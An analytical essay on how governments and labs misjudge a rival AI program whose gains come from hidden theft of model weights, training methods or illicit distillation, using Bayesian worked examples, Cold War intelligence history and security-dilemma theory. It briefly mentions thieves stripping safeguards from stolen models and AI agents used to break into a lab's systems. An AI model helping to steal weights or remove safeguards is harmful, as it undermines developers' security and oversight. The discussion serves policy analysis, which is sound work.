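# Misjudging a rival AI program when its progress comes from hidden theft

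## What the observer sees, and what hidden theft conceals

Governments and AI laboratories try to judge how capable one another's programs are, how fast they will improve and what their owners intend. They rely mostly on results, such as released models and test scores, and on whatever they can learn about staff, money and chips. When a program secretly steals from another, its results are real, but an outsider who does not know of the theft will credit them to the program's own people and machines, and may then misjudge the rest of the program. American intelligence agencies faced versions of this problem with bombs and missiles during the Cold War. It arises again with AI because an AI laboratory's most valuable product is a set of computer files, which an intruder can copy without removing the originals.

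In an invented case, a foreign laboratory has for three years released models about twelve months behind the world's best. Government analysts expect the next one to be about as far behind, but it matches the best on the day it comes out, and they have to explain why. The laboratory may have hired better people, bought more chips than anyone noticed, or found a way to get more out of each chip. Its government may have made the project a national priority. The test questions may have slipped into the training data, in which case the model's scores are inflated. Or somebody may have copied a leading model from the company that trained it. The analysts have no sign of a theft, so they divide their belief among the other explanations.

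A similar real-world puzzle arose in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and claimed it had cost about $6 million to train. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* asks the question Chinese laboratories have faced since then: how can their models be so good when the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power?

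The *observer* is the state or laboratory that judges a rival's program, whether or not it is the victim of the theft. A *jump* is a gain much faster than the observer expected from the rival's earlier record. *Hidden theft* means that the rival stole a capability and the observer does not know this when it judges the program. *Indigenous capability* is what the rival can do with its own people, methods and equipment, and the rival's *trajectory* is the probable future course of its capability.

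### What a thief can take

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of numerical parameters that represent the model's knowledge. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model *open-weight*. Others keep theirs secret, and these closed models are the ones worth stealing. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes Nevo and colleagues, who explain that a set of weights is the product of computing power, processed data and improvements in algorithms, and that in some cases, though not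 all, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it.

A thief who steals a model's weights gains the finished model at once, and can remove its safeguards and train it further for new purposes. But the thief does not gain the ability to make the next model, because the weights do not come with the training data, a record of which experiments failed, or chips. The stolen model may still help with later work, since a model that writes good code can assist the thief's own engineers, and its answers can serve as training material. How much this helps depends on how good the model is at research and how many copies the thief can run.

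Theft of training methods and code works more slowly. The thief has to assemble data and chips and then train a model, which can take months, and an observer may see nothing unusual in the meantime. The benefit lasts longer, though, because a method that works for one model can often be used for its successor. The main limit is *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people gain through practice and that documents and files do not contain. For example, an engineer who has trained several large models has learned which early warning signs matter and which settings to try when a run goes wrong. Such knowledge spreads when people change employers or talk to one another, so a laboratory's conversations are also worth stealing. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations (Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested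 for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* (Compton and Casiano, 2026), citing prosecutors, reports that the device was in a conference room where staff held confidential discussions of research and product plans. The charge concerns alleged eavesdropping, not theft of weights.

A rival can also learn from a model without entering the company's systems. In *distillation*, as Bengio and colleagues define it, a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". Developers can distill their own models, for instance to make a smaller and cheaper version, and the NSA, CISA and FBI's joint US advisory on Chinese copying, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls the technique legitimate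 and useful in itself. It becomes illicit when it violates the owner's terms or involves fraud, such as the use of false accounts. OpenAI accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of illicit distillation in 2026, but also said that Moonshot had not hacked its systems or breached a database, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*.

To benefit from distillation, the rival must train a student model, which requires a competent base model, chips and engineers of its own. A laboratory that distils successfully has therefore shown some indigenous capability, whereas one that runs stolen weights has shown little beyond the ability to host a model. Still, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that companies that distil on an industrial scale see much shorter development times and lower training costs. To keep up with the frontier through distillation, however, the rival needs continued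 access to newer teacher models.

Open-weight models make the analysts' problem harder, because a rival can lawfully build on them to progress faster. Early in 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported an estimate that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. A laboratory a year behind the frontier could therefore close part of the gap this way, without theft or great talent. If it caught up with the best closed models, open models alone would not explain its progress.

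### Three ways to misjudge the rival

If the stolen model passes demanding tests, the observer in the invented case is right that the rival has a model that can pass them. The origin of the weights makes little difference to threats that depend only on what the model can do today, such as its use in cyberattacks. The observer's mistakes are in what they infer from the model's existence.

A misjudgement of *competence* credits the rival with talent and computing power that it lacks. The observer estimates the rival's resources from what other laboratories needed to build a comparable model. If the rival's known chips seem too few, the observer may conclude that it has a hidden supply or that its researchers have discovered something new. Either conclusion can affect policy. For example, officials might decide that export controls on chips have failed, when the rival still could not train such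 a model itself.

A misjudgement of *trajectory* extends the same mistake to forecasts. The laboratory in the example was twelve months behind and is now level, so an observer who extrapolates will expect it to lead by the following year. But suppose the laboratory stole the weights, steals nothing more, and continues its own research at the old pace. Its engineers will need about twelve months to build a model as good as the stolen one, and by then the leading companies will be twelve months ahead again. The observer will have mistaken a temporary advantage for a permanent change in the laboratory's speed.

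The weakest assumption behind this conclusion is perhaps the one about research pace. If the stolen model makes the thief's engineers much more productive, the gap may not fully return. If the thief still has a way into the victim's network, it can take the next model too, and its record will look like that of a laboratory that keeps pace on its own. Stolen methods would also give a longer-lasting gain than stolen weights. Hidden theft therefore makes the observer base the forecast on the wrong cause, even when the forecast is not too high. The observer watches hiring and chip purchases instead of the rival's access to other people's models.

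An observer can misjudge the rival's *intent*. A jump to the frontier can look like the product of a large secret effort, and the observer may suspect that the rival hid it to gain a decisive lead. The jump might instead have come from one successful intrusion, which cost little and which the rival's leaders may not have planned around. Theft is still an unfriendly act, so an observer who later learns of it will drop the idea of a hostile sprint but is unlikely to conclude that the rival is harmless.

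Observers can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a rival's own achievements to theft. This became a practical concern in 2026, as American officials increasingly attributed Chinese progress to extraction from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on such extraction.

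### Capabilities and intentions

Intelligence analysts have long distinguished between what a rival can do and what it intends to do. Estimates of *capabilities* cover things that exist or that someone could build, such as missiles, factories, trained crews, and data centers. Even when the evidence is poor, there is a fact to find, and it usually changes slowly. Estimates of *intentions* cover the plans of a few people, who may hide them, change them overnight, or not yet have made any. Analysts sometimes have an intercepted conversation or a well-placed agent, but more often they infer intentions from behavior, above all from what the rival builds.

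That inference is partly justified when building is expensive. A government that spends a tenth of its budget on missiles has given up other things to get them, which is a clue to its priorities. Stealing a capability requires much less sacrifice, so having it is a weaker clue. An observer who doesn't know of the theft will assume the rival paid the full cost and infer a commitment it never made. When evidence of intentions is thin, analysts may also make a *worst-case assumption*, that a rival has done or will do the most it could. A jump in capability raises that upper limit, and so raises their estimate of what the rival plans to do.

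Many of the best records of such reasoning are *National Intelligence Estimates* (NIEs). An NIE is the agreed written judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question, prepared for the president and other senior officials. The agencies debate a draft and settle on a text, and an agency that still disagrees can have its dissent noted. An estimate might state how many missiles the Soviet Union could have by a certain year and what Soviet leaders were likely to do with them. NIEs are especially useful for studying misjudgement because they are dated and analysts wrote them before they knew the answer. The government has since declassified many, so historians can compare what the agencies believed at the time with what later came out.

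### The public record on stolen weights

No comparable record exists for AI. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed and publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, but they did not conclude that the weights were safe. Some developers had promised to secure weights against criminal groups and insiders, others had made no public commitment, and research suggested that AI data centers might not withstand the most capable attackers.

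On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked them for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illicit access to their weights, and for an account of their defenses. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation, reported Khanna's warning that theft by China could wipe out the American lead with a single click. Alper also wrote that few cases of stolen weights are known, a looser statement than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*. Khanna's request suggests that he thought the public record was incomplete, though it is not evidence that a theft took place.

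None of the incidents that came to light that autumn is a confirmed case either. Cathedral, a startup that does cyber work for the US government, used AI agents to break into Anthropic's business systems in less than twelve hours through flaws in other companies' software. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts and internal messages, and that Anthropic said they had not reached source code or weights. In November the House Homeland Security Committee accused major Chinese developers of illicit distillation, saying they had harvested the outputs of American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

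How much this silence should reassure an observer depends on how likely a theft would have been to become public. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% probability that somebody has stolen a leading model's weights, and that victims notice half of such thefts, investigators confirm half of those noticed, and half of the confirmed cases become public. Only one theft in eight would then reach the public record, so the absence of a known case should lower the analyst's probability from 20% to about 18%. If each of the three steps succeeded nine times in ten, the same absence should lower it to about 6%. These figures are illustrative, but there are reasons to think the real rates are closer to the first set.

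Detection is imperfect. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a careful thief tries to leave no trace. In the Cathedral case, where the intruder meant to report the intrusion, Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Confirming a theft can take much longer than detecting a breach. When the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence discovered a breach of an unclassified system in November 2026, officials did not say who was responsible or whether any data had left the network, although people familiar with the investigation pointed to China, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

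Even when a theft is discovered, it may not be made public. The company may keep it secret to avoid alarming customers and investors, and a government that learns of it through its own spies may keep quiet to protect them. The House committees' report, for example, has a classified annex. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked trusted systems for sharing incident reports and threat intelligence as the field's second most important need.

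AI companies do not hide every loss, since they published detailed accusations of distillation in 2026. But those accusations were about customers who broke the rules, and the evidence was in the companies' own logs. Admitting that weights were stolen would expose a failure of the company's own security, so fewer companies would probably volunteer it. Lists of confirmed cases also have a selection effect, because they cannot include thefts that are still hidden.

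### Where other evidence can come from

The evidence on how observers misjudge a rival whose progress comes from hidden theft is indirect. Formal reasoning can show what an observer ought to infer from a jump in the rival's progress under certain assumptions, but not what real analysts do. Cold War estimates record the judgments of real analysts, but about technologies that differ from AI in important ways. Experiments and exercises let researchers vary what participants know, but they are less realistic. The explanations people gave for Chinese AI progress in 2025 and 2026 concern the right technology, but the full truth about that progress is not yet public. Technical tests can sometimes show whether one model derives from another, if the observer has enough access to both.

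Only some of the historical cases involved theft. The Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb with the help of secrets that the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others had passed from the wartime American project. The Farewell dossier, a set of KGB documents that a Soviet officer gave to French intelligence in the early 1980s, revealed a large program to acquire Western technology. In the Cox report of 1999, a US House committee accused China of stealing nuclear weapon designs. Hidden theft cannot explain the errors in two other cases, which belong to the history of estimation. During the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, Americans feared a nonexistent Soviet lead in long-range missiles. In 1976, a panel of outside experts called Team B reread the CIA's evidence on Soviet intentions and reached darker conclusions.

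## What a jump shows about a rival's ability: the reasoning

A jump is evidence that a rival is better than the observer had thought only if a strong program would have been more likely to make it than a weak one. The observer can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, to calculate how much the jump should change their view. They list the possible explanations and give each a *prior*, its probability before the jump. They then multiply each prior by the probability of a jump if that explanation were true. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives that explanation's new probability, or *posterior*. The posteriors add up to 100%, so if the observer leaves an explanation off the list, its share goes to the others.

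### Theft as a missing explanation

The numbers in this example are invented. An observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is exceptional, meaning that its indigenous capability is far greater than its record suggests. For example, its researchers might be unusually skilled, or it might have computing power that nobody has noticed. Otherwise, the rival is ordinary. Without theft, an exceptional rival has a 0.30 chance of making a jump in a given year, and an ordinary one has a 0.02 chance.

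Suppose the observer does not consider theft. When the jump comes, the product for an exceptional rival is 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.060, and for an ordinary one it is 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016. The observer's probability that the rival is exceptional therefore rises from 20% to 0.060 / (0.060 + 0.016), or 79%.

Now suppose a rival of either type has a 10% chance of having stolen a leading model, and that a theft leads to a jump 90% of the time. This gives four possibilities.

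| Rival | Prior | Chance of a jump | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional, no theft | 18% | 0.30 | 0.0540 | 34% |
| Exceptional, theft | 2% | 0.90 | 0.0180 | 11% |
| Ordinary, no theft | 72% | 0.02 | 0.0144 | 9% |
| Ordinary, theft | 8% | 0.90 | 0.0720 | 45% |

The probability that the rival is exceptional falls to about 45%, and the probability of theft is about 57%. (These add up to more than 100% because an exceptional rival can also steal.) The most likely single explanation is an ordinary rival with a stolen model, which the observer had previously left out. Once the observer allows for theft, a jump is only about three times as likely from an exceptional rival as from an ordinary one, down from 15 times, so it is much weaker evidence of which type the rival is.

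The answer depends heavily on the prior for theft:

| Prior for theft | Rival is exceptional | Theft took place |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79% | 0% |
| 1% | 73% | 11% |
| 5% | 56% | 38% |
| 10% | 45% | 57% |
| 20% | 35% | 75% |
| 50% | 25% | 92% |

Raising the assumed probability of theft from 0% to 5% lowers the observer's confidence that the rival is excellent by 23 points, while raising it from 20% to 50% lowers that confidence by only 10. An observer who leaves out theft for simplicity because it seems unlikely can therefore be badly wrong.

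Nobody has a good estimate of this prior. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the likelihood that adversaries will steal frontier weights as an open research question, and judges that AI projects' security is far too weak to stop a state. The prior should cover more than the theft of weights. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that less ambitious operations could also erase a substantial part of a leading developer's lead.

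The jump alone cannot distinguish skill from hidden computing power, because in the example both make a jump equally likely. Suppose that of the 20% prior for an exceptional rival, 15 points were for skill and 5 for hidden chips. The observer then checks customs records and satellite images, which would reveal hidden chips 80% of the time, and finds nothing. If the observer has left out theft, the probability of exceptional skill rises from 59% to 70%. If they gave theft a 10% prior, skill rises only from 34% to 38%, and theft rises from 57% to 60%. An observer who never considered theft therefore treats the failure to find chips as more evidence of the rival's skill, even though it fits theft just as well.

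### What a thief still has to learn

The example gives every thief a 90% chance of a jump, regardless of ability. That would be much too high for most military technology, because stolen documents leave out their writers' tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that such knowledge is crucial to building nuclear weapons, and that if a generation of designers left no successors, anyone who later wanted a bomb would in some respects have to reinvent it.

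Their evidence included attempts to copy the first American plutonium bomb. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the research, Mackenzie and Spinardi note that Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design in June 1945. Soviet designers set out only to copy it, but still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Those four years don't measure missing know-how alone, since the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. But Britain, which had sent scientists to work on the American project, also took longer than the Americans.

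A better test came in 1952, when the United States government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Its designers had all the written knowledge of the original laboratory at Los Alamos. Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that their first two tests failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device stayed up. The designers were trying new designs and materials, which probably explains part of the failure. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons program but makes the program fail more often at first, cost more and take longer.

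Outsiders can struggle to tell how much a program has learned. Dennis suggests that intelligence agencies misunderstood Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War because they did not know how skilled the Iraqis were. They apparently expected Iraq to build on what other states had already achieved. Instead, Iraq was enriching uranium with calutrons, a type of machine the Americans had used during the Second World War.

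Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that modern weapons have become so complex that copying them requires a large *absorptive capacity*, meaning the laboratories, factories, skilled workers and accumulated experience that let a country use foreign technology. For example, the Soviet Union learned from the Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

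Gilli and Gilli mainly compare two rising powers, Germany and China. Germany needed only three to five years to match HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made earlier ones obsolete in 1906. China had far more help with its J-20 stealth fighter. Between 2007 and 2011, its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. Yet the J-20 entered service only in 2017, some twenty years after work on it began, and Gilli and Gilli judge it inferior to the American F-22. Even the country that first built such a machine can find it hard to build again. The United States stopped producing the F-22 in 2011 and found six years later that restarting would cost $10 billion.

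In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Gady (2019) asked the Gillis about objections to their work. They said the most common one came from political scientists, who argued that a state with enough political will can find a way. The Gillis replied that some production skills take a long time to acquire. China had been working on fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent over $20 billion on them in the past decade, but its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

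Two cases are a weak basis for a general law, and some of the evidence about the J-20's faults comes from anonymous sources. The journal that published the article also ran an exchange about it (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2019)). Robert Farley, in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), accepted the argument for very advanced systems but objected that many military technologies that spread between countries are much easier to master. According to the Gillis' reply in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), he also noted that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else.

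This literature affects how likely the observer should think a jump is after a theft. If the stolen material is hard to exploit, a jump is still good evidence of skill. Suppose the rival stole designs or methods, which only a capable program can use well. An exceptional rival might then have a 0.60 chance of a jump after the theft, and an ordinary one only 0.10. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the probability that the rival is exceptional is 75%, almost as high as for the observer who never thought of theft.

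### Why weights are easier to use than blueprints

Weights are different, because they are the working product itself. Gilli and Gilli quote the former US defense secretary Ashton Carter and his coauthors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Weights consist entirely of written-down numbers. They are explicit knowledge, which Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, following Spinardi and MacKenzie, defines as information that people can store, copy and transfer impersonally, for instance in computer files. A fighter's blueprints are explicit too, but someone still has to build the fighter, whereas a copied model runs as well as the original on suitable hardware.

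Dennis gives a closer parallel from biology. When the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Manufacturers later built a machine that carries out the procedure, so laboratories now need only someone who can operate it. Training a model similarly stores the results of its developers' skill in a file. A thief can then, as Gekker and colleagues put it, replicate the model's capabilities while bypassing the research behind them. The 90% figure is therefore reasonable for stolen weights if the thief can run them.

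Running a stolen model may be expensive. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which the computing power for training stays at roughly the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while the computing power for answering users grows a hundredfold. A thief who wanted to serve as many users as the leading companies do would spend much more on running the stolen model than its owner had spent on training it. A rival that serves a demanding model to millions of people must therefore have access to a lot of chips, whether or not it stole the model. High test scores alone are not evidence of this, because testing a model requires only a few copies.

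The tacit-knowledge argument applies again once the thief wants a better model. The thief can adapt the stolen model, but its weights do not contain the know-how to train a successor from scratch.

### Forecasting the next year

Suppose the leading laboratory is at 100 on some scale of capability and gains 15 points a year, while the rival is at 80 and gains 10. A year later, the leader is at 115. The rival would have reached 90 through its own work, but it steals the leader's model and also reaches 115. To an observer who does not know about the theft, the rival appears to have gained all 35 points through its own work.

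If the observer expects another year like it, they will forecast 150 for the rival, when the leader will be at only 130. If the rival builds on the stolen model at its own rate, it will reach 125 and start to fall behind again. If it steals again a year later, it will reach 130. The forecast is therefore 25 points too high in the first case and 20 in the second, and the observer wrongly expects the rival to take the lead.

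Even 125 may be too high, because the rival may not be able to improve a stolen model as easily as one of its own. If it cannot improve the stolen model at all, it will still be at 115 a year later, and its own research will have reached only 100. At 10 points a year, that research would take two and a half years to go from 90 to 115, and by then the leader would be above 150.

Theft could also speed up a rival's later progress in AI. Unlike a stolen fighter, which engineers designing the next one can use only as an example to study, a stolen model can help with the research itself. *Against racing to AGI* discusses the extreme case, an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI at each level of capability rapidly makes the next level possible. A rival that entered such a process by stealing a model could keep accelerating.

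In the example, the forecast of 150 would be right only if the stolen model raised the rival's pace from 10 points a year to 35, or three and a half times its old pace. A much smaller rise, to 15 points a year, would take the rival to 130 and keep it level with the leader, just as stealing a second model would. An observer who sees the two laboratories level for a second year therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the rival is still stealing or has begun to do better research with what it stole.

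The size of the speed-up depends on what the rival was using before. If its engineers already had a good open-weight model, the theft adds only the difference between that model and the stolen one. The leader's researchers also have the stolen model, since it is their own, so their 15 points may already include part of any speed-up. Research with AI also needs chips to run many copies of the model and the experiments they propose, so a rival with few chips might get excellent advice but be unable to test most of it.

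An observer who is unsure what caused the jump should keep the two forecasts separate, because averaging 125 and 150 gives 137.5, which neither explanation predicts. The observer could more usefully say that the rival will probably be either slightly behind the leader or well ahead, depending on how it made the jump, and then look for evidence of how it did so.

### Blaming theft for a rival's own work

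An observer who suspects theft too readily also makes a serious mistake. With a 50% prior for theft in the first example, a jump makes the observer 92% sure of theft and raises the probability that the rival is exceptional only from 20% to 25%. If the rival made the jump itself and can repeat it, it will be at 150 the next year while the observer expects 125, an error of 25 points, as large as the one in the other direction. The leading laboratory may put its effort into guarding its files when it should be improving its research, and officials may conclude that the rival will stall as soon as they cut off its access.

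Such suspicion often has some basis. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) describes the Chinese military's approach to technology as "absorptive", with most of its technical effort going into using inventions from elsewhere, acquired by means including purchases, reverse engineering and theft. But a country that copies may also be learning, and an observer who dismisses its work as imitation can miss this. Japan's navy in 1905 consisted mostly of British-made warships. As Gilli and Gilli recount, the Japanese bought foreign examples, tested them exhaustively and improved on them, and by 1912–13 they had two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

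Resemblance can also mislead the observer. *Something old, something new* (The Strategist, 2025) points out that China's KJ-600 radar plane copies the American E-2 Hawkeye down to the arrangement of its tail fins, which the designers could see worked and had no reason to change. The article also argues that two new Chinese combat aircraft, revealed at the end of 2024, should have ended the idea that China's industry only copies. An engineer who joined the aircraft maker Chengdu in the late 1990s could have worked on four new fighters, while an American counterpart might have worked on one. If experience matters as much as Gilli and Gilli think, this is a reason to expect more from Chinese designers than the J-20's early troubles suggested. A former Australian intelligence analyst, writing for the Lowy Institute about 2025, recalled that people generally underestimate how fast China's military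 is modernizing.

A rival can also be both skilled and a thief. USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* attributed better Chinese weapons to improved manufacturing at home combined with access to foreign technology, through trade as well as espionage. An exceptional program might even be better at stealing. Suppose that in the first example an exceptional rival has a 20% chance of having stolen a model and an ordinary one has a 5% chance. After a jump, there is a 62% chance that the rival is exceptional and a 53% chance that it stole a model. Proof of theft would therefore not show that this rival was weak.

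A suspicious observer may find it hard to change their mind, because further success also fits the theory of theft. Whether a second jump raises or lowers their estimate of the rival's ability depends on how they think theft works. Suppose the rival in the first example, where the prior for theft is 10%, makes another jump the following year. If each year brings a separate 10% chance of theft, the second jump raises the probability that the rival is exceptional from 45% to about 74%. If the 10% is instead the chance that the rival has lasting access to the leader's network, which makes a jump 90% likely every year, the second jump lowers that probability to about 33% and raises the probability of theft to 83%.

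Some results would be more informative. A rival that only copies cannot be better than the laboratory it copies from, so if it reached 150 while the leader was at 130, copying alone would not explain it. Copying alone also would not explain an ability that no other model has, or a published training method that outsiders can reproduce. Technical comparisons of the two models may also help. A modest lead over the source would be weaker evidence, since a thief might improve a stolen model a little before releasing it.

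### What the calculation can settle

If theft is equally likely for both types of rival and helps them equally, adding it to the list of possible explanations always makes a jump weaker evidence of exceptional ability. This follows mathematically, whatever the particular numbers, but it fails if those conditions do not hold. For example, if only an exceptional rival could carry out the theft, including theft would raise the probability that the rival is exceptional from 79% to 82%. Anyone arguing that a jump shows little about a rival therefore needs some reason to believe that a mediocre program could have stolen the model and run it.

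The calculation does not determine which priors the observer should use. An analyst who starts with a 1% probability of theft will conclude that the rival is 73% likely to be exceptional, while a colleague who starts at 20% will conclude that it is 35% likely, and both will have reasoned correctly from the same jump. An investigation of the leading laboratory's network might settle their disagreement, but further study of the rival's test scores will not. An estimate of the rival's ability also does not show whether it is hostile, because that depends on what its leaders want and what they think the observer is doing.

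## When a jump is read as hostile intent: the security dilemma

An observer who sees a jump also has to decide what the rival means to do with it. Governments often judge a rival's motives from its weapons, and scholars of international politics have long studied why they get this wrong. Much of that work starts from the *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe and prompt them to respond.

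Herz (1950) named the problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He argued that groups living side by side without a common authority fear attack, so they gather power to protect themselves. This makes their neighbors less secure, and the neighbors prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, the competition continues. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states have fewer harmless ways to protect themselves than householders, who can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

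In 1951, the historian Herbert Butterfield argued that a government that knows it means no harm finds it hard to believe its rival's fear is real, even though the rival cannot see into its mind. Jervis gives an example from the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Senator Tom Connally agreed that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the treaty, just as only burglars need fear a law against burglary. A government that reasons this way will treat a rival's objections, or the weapons the rival builds in reply, as proof of guilt.

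In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis set out two accounts of how such conflicts grow. In the *spiral model*, states that want only security compete and damage their relations through their reactions to one another (summarized in Glaser's 1997 *The Security Dilemma Revisited*). In the *deterrence model*, one side wants to expand and will push harder if the other looks weak. The two models call for opposite policies, because threats make a spiral worse and concessions encourage an aggressor. Jervis thinks the British made the mistake of conceding to an aggressor in the 1930s, when their view of how the First World War began led them to treat Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

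### Offense, defense and AI

Jervis uses two variables to explain why the security dilemma is worse in some periods than in others. The first, the *offense-defense balance*, is whether it is easier to attack or to defend. He measures it by how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack, and by whether striking first gives an advantage. The second is whether outsiders can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

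| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | The most dangerous case: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | States still alarm one another, but all can be fairly safe |
| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but attack is tempting | The safest case: aggressors reveal themselves and have little chance of success |

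AI systems seem hard to classify as offensive or defensive. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into other people's systems, and a high test score looks the same either way. Data centers are also hard to classify, because the same chips can train models for medicine and for war. Some measures are plainly defensive, such as protecting a country's own model weights or repairing its hospitals' software, but these do not produce a jump in capability.

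Whether AI favors attack is less certain. Defenders who get a new model early can use it to find and fix flaws in their systems before anyone exploits them. But many organizations are slow to install fixes, and an attacker may need only one unfixed flaw. Hidden theft helps the attacker because the defenders don't know they need to hurry.

Leaders' beliefs about the balance between offense and defense may matter more than the truth. Jervis writes that European governments before 1914 thought offense had a large advantage, although trenches and machine guns turned out to favor defense. Leaders who expect the first country with very advanced AI to dominate the rest would see any rival's jump as a threat, even if they were wrong about AI. The present situation therefore probably belongs in the top row of the table, and leaders' expectations may determine which column they act on.

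### Why suddenness looks like a plan

New weapons usually take time to build and are hard to hide, so Jervis expects peaceful states to have some warning before a rival can attack. A jump removes that warning. He also notes that weapons which depend on surprise are almost always offensive. So an observer who thinks the jump came from a large secret effort may conclude that the rival hid the work because it planned to use the result against others.

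A thief has reason to keep quiet whatever its plans, because the victim might close the gap in its defenses or retaliate if it learned of the theft. Concealment is therefore weaker evidence of a thief's intentions than of those of a government that hides its own large research program.

Observers are sometimes right to be suspicious of unexplained arms. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what the extra weapons were for. But Jervis warns that inferring hostile intent this way is often wrong, because states underestimate how threatening they look to others. The rival may sincerely believe it needs more weapons for defense.

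The arithmetic used earlier for a rival's ability also shows how much the cause of a jump matters for judging the rival's intent. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival is *hostile*, meaning that it would use an advantage to attack or coerce others, and a 70% chance that it is a *security-seeker*, which wants only to protect itself. Suppose also that hostile rivals run secret crash programs with probability 0.6 and security-seekers with probability 0.2. If the observer attributes the jump to such a program, the probability of hostility rises to (0.30 × 0.6) / (0.30 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 0.2), or 56%.

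Now suppose the rival really stole the model. The right figure depends on how often each type of rival steals:

| What the rival did | Chance if hostile | Chance if security-seeking | Probability of hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a secret crash program | 0.6 | 0.2 | 56% |
| Stole, where security-seekers often steal | 0.5 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Stole, where security-seekers seldom steal | 0.5 | 0.1 | 68% |

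Theft can thus be stronger or weaker evidence of hostile intent than a crash program. If security-seekers steal almost as readily as aggressive states, theft is weak evidence, and the observer should stay close to the original 30%. If usually only aggressive states dare to steal, theft is more alarming than a crash program. With these numbers, the two are equally strong evidence when security-seekers steal with a probability of about 0.17.

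A rival that steals a model may be acting defensively or with hostile intent. A government that fears falling behind and cannot build a comparable model has a strong defensive reason to steal one, and many governments spy even on their friends. But a government that mainly wants to avoid conflict may decide not to steal if it expects severe retaliation. An investigator could learn more from what else the intruders did. Either type of rival might have sent intruders who only copied files, but a hostile purpose would be more likely if they also left software that could shut down power stations.

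An observer who cannot tell whether a crash program or a theft caused a jump can still allow for both. Suppose either one always produces a jump, and each type of rival decides whether to steal independently of whether to run a crash program. The probability that the rival is hostile, given a jump, is then about 40% if security-seekers often steal and about 55% if they seldom do. The observer who forgot about theft and arrived at 56% would, by accident, be almost right if security-seekers seldom steal.

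### When peaceful intentions are not enough

Even an observer who correctly judges that a rival is peaceful may worry about what the rival will do once it is stronger. Leaders cannot bind their successors, as Jervis notes, or even their own future selves. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. James Fearon used it in 1995 to explain why states sometimes fight even though war is costly and some compromise would leave both better off. A rising state may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can force it to keep the promise. A declining state may then start a *preventive war* to avoid a worse position later.

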